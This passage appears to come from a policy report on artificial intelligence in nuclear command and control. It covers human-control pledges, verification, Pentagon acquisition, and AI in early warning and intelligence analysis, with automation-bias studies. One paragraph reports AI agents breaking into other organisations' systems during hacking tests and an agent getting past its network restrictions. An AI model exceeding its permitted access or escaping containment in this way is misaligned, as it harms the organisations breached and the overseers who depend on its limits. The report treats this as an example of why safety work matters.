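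India's promise could be broader than it looks, since "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" might include decisions to move them or put them on alert. Russia's is the hardest to interpret, because a person who can overrule a machine and a person who approved its design both play a decisive role.

### Section 1638 and a stronger bill

Congress wrote its own version into section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions takes "positive human actions". This presumably means that someone has to do something, such as turn a key or enter a code. Failing to object would not count, so the section seems to rule out both full automation and systems that keep a human on the loop only to veto their actions.

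The clause covers only the steps after the president has decided. If the president ordered retaliation because software had misread an attack, people could carry out the order without violating the clause. It is also a statement of policy that uses "should", whereas a ban would use "shall not". Still, it is harder to undo than the other American promises, because a new administration can replace a posture review by itself but needs Congress to repeal a law.

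In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House of Representatives proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. A spending ban is stronger than a policy statement because officials who ignore it break the law, and auditors can trace the money. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

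Congress could also require the Pentagon to report on how it uses AI in nuclear systems, or write limits on the most sensitive functions into a future defence act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists both as options. Reports would at least let Congress check whether the Pentagon was following the policy.

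### The UN resolution and the countries that opposed it

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons, though Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that explain how they will apply this principle and that rule out systems that by themselves start a decision to use nuclear weapons. States can choose how much to report about these policies, and the resolution creates no body to check them.

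The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. UN Press lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

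France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution and complained in their *Explanation of vote* (2025) that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the same paragraph they repeated their 2022 promise to keep human control of every critical step. Australia also wanted more balance but voted in favour, and Japan abstained for a similar reason. So the complaint probably doesn't fully explain the three votes against, particularly as the three governments had already promised human control.

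Part of the explanation, at least for the United States, may be that it did not want the UN involved. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one the year before. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that American diplomats warned the broader text could lead to "a global governance regime". This explanation fits Britain and France less well, because they did not vote against the broader resolution.

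Russia gave more detailed reasons, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that countries should discuss nuclear AI alongside other strategic stability issues, and mainly among nuclear-armed states. He also called the resolution premature because countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, which would leave any promise open to many interpretations.

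Russia had used the same argument the previous December to reject the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements. It accepted that human control is an important limit on weapons that use AI, and that a person bears responsibility for a decision to use force. But it objected that the phrase has no clear definition in international law. It rejected "forms and degree of human involvement" and a list of technical terms, including "predictability" and "explainability", for the same reason.

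Russia has a point, because a promise like its own "decisive role" can mean little without definitions. Switzerland voted for the resolution but also complained that the text did not deal with the specifics of human control over nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). But countries are unlikely to agree on definitions if they keep rejecting the discussions that might produce them. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear states is less convincing because, in July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear states on how to put the principle into practice.

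### Missing definitions, inspections and rules

Even basic terms lack agreed definitions. Su and colleagues found that governments may equate "human control" with a human in the loop, a human on the loop or some other arrangement. Chinese specialists use "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly for software and technical systems, while the American term is much broader. If the two governments negotiated a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, they might sign the same text but understand it to cover different things.

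In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Five months later, participants at a Federation of American Scientists meeting took it as fact that some components already contained AI. Both could be right if they meant different kinds of software by "AI".

Verification would be difficult even with perfect definitions. Inspectors who enforce a limit on missiles can count silos and submarines, but a launch centre looks the same from outside whether a person or a program gives the order. Suppose Russia let American inspectors watch two officers turn their keys. They would learn that people could launch the missiles, but not whether a program could too. To rule that out, they would have to examine the software and wiring, which would show them how to attack the system. The Russians could also install different software after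 the inspectors left. Forty years after Perimeter went on duty, outsiders still disagree about how much of it was automatic.

The promises also give little guidance on AI that does not launch anything. Suppose a program summarises intelligence reports for Strategic Command and makes an ambiguous Russian troop movement seem threatening. Biden and Xi's statement and section 1638 would permit this. The three-power promise might require somebody to check the summary, but the governments haven't said who, how carefully, or whether the president should know that AI wrote it.

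### What any state has given up

There seems to be no public example of a government cancelling a project or removing software because of these promises, as we would expect if they were slowing automation. A government could have dropped a secret plan, but human control appears to predate the promises. American rules required people to carry out launches long before 2022, and the Air Force's 2020 software manual already required two distinct human actions before the final launch signal. In the Soviet Union, Marshal Akhromeyev apparently rejected a fully automatic trigger in the 1980s, when no international promise ruled one out. The three-power paper itself refers to long-standing policy, so it did not announce a change.

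States that were later to promise to keep a person in the decision also don't seem to have automated sooner. India made its statement in 2026, four years after the United States, Britain and France, but there is no sign that it handed launch decisions to software in the meantime. This comparison is weak because nuclear states are so secretive, but it is what we would expect if they had kept people in the decision for reasons other than their promises.

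The promise to keep a person involved in informing decisions has not kept AI out of that work. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. He evidently saw no conflict between the plan and the promise, and the promise is worded so loosely that there may not be one.

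The United States removed the promise to keep a person in nuclear decisions from the 2023 declaration because some countries disliked it and the United States wanted more of them to sign. The removal put the United States at no military disadvantage, since its own policy stayed the same.

The states that made these promises have given up, at least on paper, the option of threatening automatic retaliation. Once the British government has promised that a person will always decide, it can't easily tell an enemy that a computer will. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments suggest that such threats might sometimes work, but there is no sign that Britain, France or the United States ever wanted to make them. Russia got some use out of the threat when Medvedev mentioned the Dead Hand in July 2025, and its vague report the following year leaves it free to make it again.

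So far, the promises seem to record a choice that governments had already made because they feared accidents, wanted to keep power in the leader's hands and didn't trust the technology. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, gave the last reason openly in December 2024. Su and colleagues quote him as calling it "currently impractical" to replace people in nuclear decisions, because the AI being introduced even for routine work had not been fully studied. That reason could disappear as the technology improves, and a promise would then matter more.

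### Useful first steps or an illusion of safety

Shanahan calls the Biden–Xi agreement important, but only a beginning. One argument for such promises is that they are easiest to make before anyone wants to break them. If a future president asked for automatic retaliation, advisers could point to section 1638 and to statements by two administrations, and allies could ask why the United States had changed its position. The promise has survived a change of government, even though the Trump administration has loosened many other rules on AI. But it has not yet been tested by a leader who wanted to automate a launch.

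Australia's delegate made a related argument when voting for the UN resolution, saying the text sends a "demand signal" that other countries expect human control and openness about nuclear policy. The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year, so the nuclear states would have to keep explaining themselves.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that without measurable limits on risk, promises to keep humans in the loop provide "little more than an illusion of safety". A government could keep its promise and still start a war by mistake, because software could give people false information or work too fast for them to supervise. People may also trust the software too much (automation bias) or reject a correct warning.

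One proposal is for governments to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, whatever technology they use. The idea comes from nuclear power. In 1986 American regulators decided that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Engineers estimate this risk by listing the faults that could start an accident and multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails to stop it.

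Suppose an AI system falsely reports a missile attack once a year. The automatic checks miss 1 such error in 100, the officers on duty miss 1 in 100 of those, and the leadership would launch on 1 in 1,000 of the warnings that reach it. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 10 million a year, right at the proposed limit. But if the officers caught only half of the errors that reached them because they trusted the automatic checks, the chance would be 1 in 200,000, or 50 times higher, even though the promise to keep a human in the loop would still be met.

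The calculation shows which safeguard needs attention, but its inputs have to be estimated. A country would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show from experience that it met the limit, so the estimate would depend on judgements about parts of the system. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that governments may find the risk impossible to estimate, or unacceptable even at its lowest. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

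Their approach has another drawback, because a limit on risk alone would allow full automation if a government could argue that its machine was safe enough. A rule that a person must act is crude, but officials cannot use a risk calculation to get around it. Having both would probably be safer, as with nuclear power, where regulators set risk targets and still require several layers of protection.

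The first option on the Federation of American Scientists' list is for the government to set limits for each function the software performs, with "firebreaks" between them. A program that the military approved for scheduling maintenance could not gradually start ranking threats without a new review, new tests and new authorisation. This would deal with the stage that existing promises handle worst, and a government could introduce it without a treaty. Shanahan suggests an even simpler rule for that stage, which would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

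Governments could borrow definitions from the talks on autonomous weapons. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 UN report that lists what a person needs in order to be in control, including enough information about the weapon and the situation, the ability to change its task, and the ability to stop it. Nuclear states could work out what each item means for a launch. Commanders can't recall a ballistic missile, so the ability to stop it would have to come before launch. Nuclear states could also agree on which features of AI they find most dangerous in each part of nuclear command.

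None of these proposals solves the problem of verification. But the United States could adopt firebreaks and disclosure at home, where Congress and government auditors with security clearances could check whether officials complied.

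## Procurement, old equipment and the incentives of officials

A president who wanted to automate nuclear command would probably wait years for the result, because the Department of Defense takes a long time to buy its most expensive equipment. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the expected time from the start of a major programme to its first usable equipment at just over 12 years. Much of this delay is unrelated to doubts about automation, and it affects radios and aircraft as much as AI.

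### From requirement to use

Suppose an Air Force office wants a program that predicts which radios in its command posts are about to fail. The program has no influence over weapons, and nobody objects to it.

The office first writes a requirement, which describes what the program has to do. Traditionally it settles the details before design starts, so engineers may build what users wanted several years earlier.

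The office then needs money. The department prepares each budget about two years before spending it, so an office that recognises a need in late 2026 may have to wait until October 2028 for funds of its own. If Congress has not passed a budget by then, the office usually cannot start new projects with temporary funding. According to GAO, a gap of this kind delayed an order for the Army's hypersonic missile launchers by six months.

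Awarding a contract typically takes another 12 to 18 months under the older procedures, according to Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*. (Both men used to run the Pentagon's operational test office.)

Before a program can run on a military network, a security official has to grant an *authority to operate*, a formal decision to accept the risk of running it. Courtney (2026), a naval officer who studies how the services buy AI, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Approval for one network often doesn't carry over to another. For example, an Army program cleared for a base's office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it on devices in the field. If the Air Force certified a program that predicts aircraft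 engine failures, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not have to read the Air Force's results.

In operational testing, ordinary crews use the program in realistic conditions. If the program contains AI, the testers need data that the contractor did not use for training, and they may have to collect and label it themselves.

Funding takes two years, the contract takes 12 to 18 months and security approval takes three to six months. The total is between three and four years, not counting the time to write or test the program. This is a rough estimate, because some steps can overlap and an office with spare funds can skip the wait for funding. Ready-made commercial software can also arrive much sooner, as the department's chatbots did.

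A manager at a software company could pay for the same program out of this year's budget, release it to one customer in a hundred, and withdraw it if it caused trouble. GAO found that leading companies start with a basic version that customers find useful, improve it in short cycles, and keep checking whether it is still worth the money. In effect, customers do some of the testing, which is acceptable when a bad version causes complaints and the company can replace it the next day.

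The 12-year average includes submarines and aircraft, so it overstates how long software alone takes. But programmes that consist largely of software can be just as slow. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. FORGE, the new ground system for missile-warning satellites, also took longer than planned. It began on a fast-track procedure with a five-year limit, and when that ran out, the Space Force moved it to a different procedure to finish the work.

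The fast track has disappointed partly because offices used it for technology that wasn't ready. Of 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which relied on proven technology, reached full production within five years. A faster procedure therefore seems to help most when the product already works, which would not be true of software for assessing nuclear attacks.

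The department also has fewer people to do the buying. In the first half of 2025 it approved over 48,000 employees, or 6.3% of its workforce, for a voluntary resignation scheme. One programme office lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. Another office told GAO that it takes eight months to a year to hire someone from outside government, get them a security clearance and teach them enough to be useful.

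### What nuclear command adds

The 250 or so systems in US nuclear command belong to several services and commands. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Air Force Needs to Focus Sustainment of Nuclear Command*, an older GAO audit found that the Air Force had about 70% of the total and managed 62 of its systems as a single "weapon system." The Air Force understood these systems' short-term needs better than their long-term ones.

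The E-6B command aircraft shows how divided responsibility complicates replacement. The Navy flies it to relay orders to missile submarines, but it also serves as the airborne command post for the Air Force's land-based missiles. The Navy's planned replacement, the E-130J, will only relay orders to the submarines. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025 officials were still studying how to provide the command post, and that the Navy is upgrading the old aircraft to last until fiscal 2038. Congress set up a council to oversee nuclear command in its defence act for fiscal 2014, but some members of Congress still doubt that the defence department can set priorities for modernising it.

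Isolated networks slow automation further. A phone downloads its updates overnight, but a technician may have to carry each update by hand to every site where the machines have no outside connection. Isolation also made the old floppy-disk messaging system hard to hack, so engineers can't remove that isolation just to save time. Developers who want to train AI on warning data need security clearances and approved computers, which excludes most of the people and much of the equipment at a commercial AI laboratory.

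A nuclear command system also has to keep working while it is being upgraded. A bank can take its website offline on a Sunday night to change systems, but a nuclear state must be able to retaliate at all times, so old and new equipment have to run side by side. If a command post and a missile base each use both an old and a new radio during the changeover, engineers have four combinations to test instead of one. If a relay aircraft between them also has two radios, there are eight. Every further link that is halfway through an upgrade doubles the number.

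The United States is replacing much of its nuclear force at once, so these overlaps are common. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM: Modernization Effort ‘Once-In-Every-Other-Generation’* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, called it a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort that covers missiles, submarines, bombers, nuclear command and the integration of AI.

### Sentinel's schedule

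The largest test of this effort is Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III. The Air Force began developing it in September 2020. In January 2024 the expected cost rose so far above the original estimate that the law required the Pentagon to justify continuing. That July the Pentagon put the cost at about $141 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate. It let the programme continue but withdrew Milestone B, the approval for full development (GAO, *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities*, 2026).

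| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Development begins | September 2020 |
| Cost breach | January 2024 |
| Pentagon continues the programme but withdraws its development approval | July 2024 |
| New development approval | Expected December 2026 |
| First test flight, from a pad above ground | Planned for June 2027 |
| Final environmental review of the new silos | Expected spring 2028 |
| First test launch from a silo | Planned for April–June 2030 |
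| Missile enters service | Planned for 2033 |

Work on the missile itself is going fairly well. The Air Force assembled a complete inert one in California in September 2026, and General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said he still expected the new approval by the end of the year. He also said, in Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026), that officials were not "anywhere near a number" for the cost. Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* gives June 2027 as the date of the first flight. The Air Force originally planned to launch that flight from a silo, but it moved the first five flights to a pad so that engineers could learn from them sooner.

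The ground facilities are a bigger problem. The programme has to replace more than 600 of them in five states, according to Scanlon's *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). The Air Force had planned to reuse the Minuteman silos, but in October 2026 it said that converting them was too costly and slow and that it would build new ones. It must therefore buy land and review the environmental effects again, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*.

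The software is also late. According to GAO's July 2026 assessment, developers had written about 18% of the code, and the total had hardly changed since late 2024 because the team had returned to the requirements. More of the code needs nuclear certification than expected, and the programme did not yet have an approved cybersecurity strategy. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile is much further along, with 12 of 14 software releases delivered, but officials still listed nuclear certification as a risk because it could require extra code and delay the programme.

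If Sentinel enters service in 2033, it will have taken about 13 years from the start of development, only a little longer than the average major programme. Nuclear certification adds work, but most of Sentinel's trouble seems to come from construction, poor early estimates and unfinished requirements, which also delay non-nuclear weapons. So Sentinel is weak evidence that the military is especially slow with nuclear equipment.

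Old and new equipment will also overlap for years. Crews will learn Sentinel while the Air Force keeps training others on Minuteman III, according to Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum*. Defense Daily's *Air Force Explores Digital HF For Sentinel* reports that the Air Force may add a digital high-frequency radio link between 2031 and 2033, depending on how the technology develops. A commander who decided in 2027 that some step in the launch centre should be automatic would be asking to change a system whose requirements were already largely settled. Sentinel's modular design should make later changes easier, but each would still need certification.

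### Replicator

The Replicator programme was a test of how much faster the Defense Department can buy conventional weapons when its leaders insist. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, with the aim of fielding thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months. Schmidt and Guertin report that project staff used flexible contracts and awarded some for new drone prototypes as little as 110 days after the original idea, at least eight months faster than usual.

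But by the deadline, in August 2025, the military had reportedly received hundreds of systems instead of thousands. Some were unreliable or too slow to manufacture, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers. Delivering hundreds of new weapons in two years is still very quick compared with 12 years. This suggests that pressure from the top can greatly shorten paperwork but does less to speed up manufacturing or software development.

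Replicator also had advantages that nuclear command lacks. Its drones did not have to replace a system already on duty, and a defective drone could be kept out of service while engineers fixed it.

### Blame, credit and caution

Officials have personal reasons to delay approvals. Suppose a program would save a service $10 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a security breach that costs $100 million. On average, the service gains $9 million a year by using it. The official who signs the approval receives none of that money but would take much of the blame for a breach. Asking for one more review is safer for them, because few people will notice if the program arrives a year late.

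Software companies have cautious employees too, but their managers worry about losing customers. Pentagon managers have different incentives. GAO wrote in June 2026 that the department often measures success by money spent rather than equipment delivered.

Senior officials have lost their jobs over mistakes with nuclear weapons, but they rarely lose them over delays. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nobody was hurt. The following June, after the Air Force had also admitted sending missile parts to Taiwan by mistake, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out its civilian head and its top general. The Air Force removed the manager of its Sentinel missile programme in 2024, but said that the cost overrun was not the reason.

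Officials are too cautious about software that can do little harm, because the blame for a failure is out of proportion to the damage. They may not be too cautious about launch software, since a mistaken launch would be so destructive that their fear of it roughly matches the public's interest in avoiding it.

Career worries also can't explain the views of people who were rewarded for promoting AI. General Shanahan's job at the Pentagon's AI centre was to spread AI through the armed forces, so he had little to gain professionally from his reservation about using it in nuclear command.

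In 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer and researcher, surveyed students at the Army and Naval war colleges, who are candidates for senior command. They tended to support adopting AI-enabled weapons even when they didn't trust the weapons enough to want to work alongside them. The survey was about conventional weapons in imagined situations, so it is weak evidence about nuclear launch. But it suggests that distrust doesn't always lead officers to resist a technology, particularly if they expect an enemy to adopt it.

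AI companies can learn from serious mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused part of its training, strengthened its controls, resumed, and began releasing a new flagship model in September. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Later in September, another OpenAI agent still got past its network restrictions, and OpenAI paused again. Each time, the engineers could study what had happened and try again, but the team behind an automatic launch system might not survive a serious mistake to do the same.

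### The 2026 AI strategy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to reverse these incentives. In his AI strategy memorandum, which Courtney quotes, he told the department to become an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He asked for the newest commercial models to be on military systems within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Officials will review the funding of exercises that make no serious use of AI, so leaving it out now also carries a risk for commanders.

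The 30-day target cannot be met while security approval takes three to six months. The memorandum lets the department's AI office make one service quickly accept another's approval, but Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles only one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He prefers a standing certificate, with several levels of assurance, that every service accepts by default.

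In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress also ordered a department-wide policy on AI security and a team to set standards for how AI models should perform and how officials should test them. The board can't waive these requirements, because they are law.

The board cannot waive statutes, but the nuclear surety standards are department policy, so in principle it might be able to waive them. That could matter for nuclear command, though there is no public sign that anyone has sought such a waiver, and presidential orders on nuclear weapons would probably prevent one.

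### Cuts to the test office

The department has also reduced independent testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 government staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, estimate that the office lost 80% of its resources.

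Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work and slowed the delivery of weapons. The services do run their own tests, and delays leave soldiers relying on older equipment. Some caution is also misplaced. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, worries that the department will be slowed by testing an AI tool for personnel records in the same way as a weapon.

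The two former directors reply that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to use a system whose limits they don't know. They also warn that a system can perform convincingly in a demonstration and still have a serious flaw that is discovered only in battle. They are defending an office they used to lead, but other evidence supports them.

One example is the Army's IVAS headset, which was supposed to project maps and night vision in front of a soldier's eyes. Soldiers criticised the first version in operational testing, but the Army produced it anyway. It did not put the second version through operational testing. GAO found that after seven years the Army had almost 10,000 headsets that were uncomfortable and no better than existing equipment. The Army will keep them in storage. The first tests gave a useful warning, so the programme failed largely because the Army did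 not act on it and then did not test again.

Testing with real users can also reveal problems that don't appear in simulation. Wallin describes how the Pentagon's dogfighting AI developed unusual manoeuvres that impressed its developers in simulation. When the AI flew a real aircraft, the same manoeuvres led the safety pilots to switch it off.

Shanahan wants faster testing, because AI may need updates within hours or days, and he has suggested training people in ordinary units to do some of it. But he thinks the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" for this. He also thinks competition with China could lead it to field systems that don't work. Schmidt and Guertin propose counting good evidence from developers' tests towards the final operational assessment, and using AI to generate test cases. They would still require a person to judge the results.

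The reforms seem most sensible where they remove delays that yield no information. Waiting two years for funding doesn't show whether a program works, and a second security review of the same evidence may add very little. But an independent test can find faults that the developer missed or didn't want to report. If reforms speed up contracts but cut that test, users get the software sooner but know less about it.

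For nuclear command, faster buying could bring better radios, displays and maintenance tools without changing who decides. It would not supply the evidence from real attacks that launch software lacks. The push for speed will probably have its first large effect on programs that sort intelligence, highlight possible threats and draft options for commanders. These programs can run on existing networks, need no new silos, and may fall outside the certification rules for software close to the weapon.

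## AI in warning, analysis and advice to decision-makers

A president who orders a nuclear strike relies on information from other people. If software selects the satellite images, drafts the summaries and ranks the options, it can influence the order without being connected to any missile. Most official promises of human control do not rule this out.

### What the US military has fielded and what it has only discussed

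The United States already uses rule-based programs to combine nuclear early-warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 officials and specialists. The participants called these programs "classic AI" because they follow rules that programmers wrote, whereas machine learning finds patterns in training data.

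Machine learning seems to be coming to warning and analysis. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that judges whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither program is known to be in use.

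*How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (The War Zone, 2025) describes further uses of AI that officers discussed at a 2025 symposium. Major General Ty Neuman, who directs planning at the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. He said a human operator could not tell which of many routes an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict equipment failures, plan upgrades and find trends in cybersecurity data.

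Strategic Command is more interested in using AI for analysis and planning. Its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, said in October 2024 that it was developing AI tools to support decisions in "complex, time-sensitive scenarios". A month later he gave the example of a president describing what they wanted to do. His staff might need a couple of hours to work out how to do it, and he would rather answer in a couple of minutes.

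| Use | Public status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Combining early-warning data with rule-based software | Fielded | Federation of American Scientists |
| Removing false missile tracks with machine learning | In development in 2024 | Agahi |
| Finding threats in combined satellite, radar and intelligence data | Planned in 2026 | Agahi |
| Preparing options for leaders | In development in 2024 | TWZ |
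| Protecting nuclear command against cyberattack | Some progress by June 2026 | Scharre and Depp |
| Routing messages to nuclear forces | Discussed in 2025 | TWZ |
| Predicting equipment failures | Discussed in 2025 | TWZ |

There seems to be no public report of a completed test of machine learning inside nuclear command. Secret projects may be further along, and other nuclear states publish even less.

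These uses carry very different risks. If a program wrongly predicts that a radio will fail, a technician replaces a good part. A bad route could delay a launch order, but it could not turn a false order into a valid one, because crews check the codes however the message arrives. Neuman also wanted a person in the loop to make sure the transmitted data are right, but by Neuman's own account that person could check the text of a message and not the choice of route. Errors in intelligence and planning tools are harder to contain because they change what people believe.

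### Shanahan's indirect pathways

Shanahan thinks automatic launch is a well-understood danger and fairly easy to prohibit. He worries more that AI in ordinary intelligence systems, conventional weapons and office software can shape a nuclear decision without anyone having approved it for that purpose. Leaders may not know that AI has influenced what they read.

Strategic Command is among the users of the Maven Smart System, so the system's output could end up in nuclear assessments. For example, an analyst might use its image recognition to count another country's missile launchers, and a colleague might then include that count in an assessment.

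Shanahan expects errors to grow when one program's output becomes another's input. An enemy could cause such errors deliberately, for example with a fake video of a leader announcing an attack or false reports that mimic the signs warning staff look for. He is also concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision. Giving an agent a task is much easier than listing everything it must not do while carrying it out.

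Human analysts also misread photographs and leave out doubts, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may not differ much from those before AI. But one model can make the same mistake in many offices at once. Its fluent summaries can also make weak evidence hard to notice, whereas a colleague who wrote a summary could at least answer questions about it.

### From a misread image to the president's briefing

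Suppose Russia and NATO are in a crisis, and a satellite photographs a Russian missile base after heavy snow. An image-recognition program mistakes six fuel lorries for mobile missile launchers that have left their shelters. An analyst could catch the error by opening the picture or asking for a radar image of the same place. But the program has marked 4,000 objects that night, so the analyst checks only those with low confidence scores.

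The six "launchers" then go into a database that counts how many launchers are outside their bases. The database stores the count but not the picture or the confidence score. A rule that kept unconfirmed detections out of the count would stop the error at this step.

Next, a language model drafts the morning summary and, because the count has risen, writes that Russian mobile missiles appear to be dispersing. Another program uses the same database to calculate a threat score, which also rises. An intelligence officer now has two reports that seem to confirm each other. The officer could trace both to a single photograph only if the programs recorded their sources.

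Planners at Strategic Command read the summary. Mobile launchers are hard to find once they scatter, so the planners move the options for an early strike to the top of their list. One of them could ask which options depend on the dispersal report, and whether an exercise would explain the dispersal. A briefer then tells the president that intelligence indicates a Russian dispersal. The president could still telephone Moscow or ask whether anyone has looked at the picture.

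A person has been in the loop at almost every step, and the president is free to do nothing. But suppose the briefing raises officials' estimate of the chance of an attack that week from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If a single sensor then gives a warning, the chance that it is real would seem to be about 20% instead of 2.5%, on the assumptions used earlier for false alarms.

Adding reviewers may help less than it seems, because in this example only the first reviewer has the picture. If that person catches 80% of errors and each of the other four catches 10%, about one error in eight reaches the president's decision (0.2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.13). If all five independently caught 80%, only one in 3,125 would. Keeping the picture attached to the claim would probably help more than adding a sixth reviewer.

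Agahi gives an example from conventional war of the danger of acting on unverified intelligence. On 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military was using AI to identify possible targets in that war. That alone doesn't show that AI caused the mistake, since people can also choose a target from bad intelligence.

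### Experiments on automation bias

The checks in this example depend on people questioning what software tells them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people do this, using about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, five of which have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy.

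After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with some knowledge, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with some knowledge trust AI too much because they don't yet know its limits. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

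A changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds correct, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

Military training may make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among the trials in these rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

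The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description had almost no effect on how often the matched members of the public changed theirs.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

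Nuclear crews have more training than cadets, so they might do even better. But the study cannot show that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its students and these cadets volunteered for the survey. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before chatbots became popular. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had plenty of training, but some of it had taught them to trust the system.

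Another difference is that the experiment's advice was wrong about half the time, while a good nuclear warning system might be right for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the software could therefore make its rare mistakes harder to catch. The experiments also did not test cases where software fails to raise an alarm and people do nothing because they are waiting for one.

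On the other hand, people tend to become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, so a commander facing nuclear war might reject a machine's correct warning, or its correct report that a warning is false. The experiments make automation bias plausible in a nuclear crisis, but they can't show how common it would be.

### Language models in simulated crises

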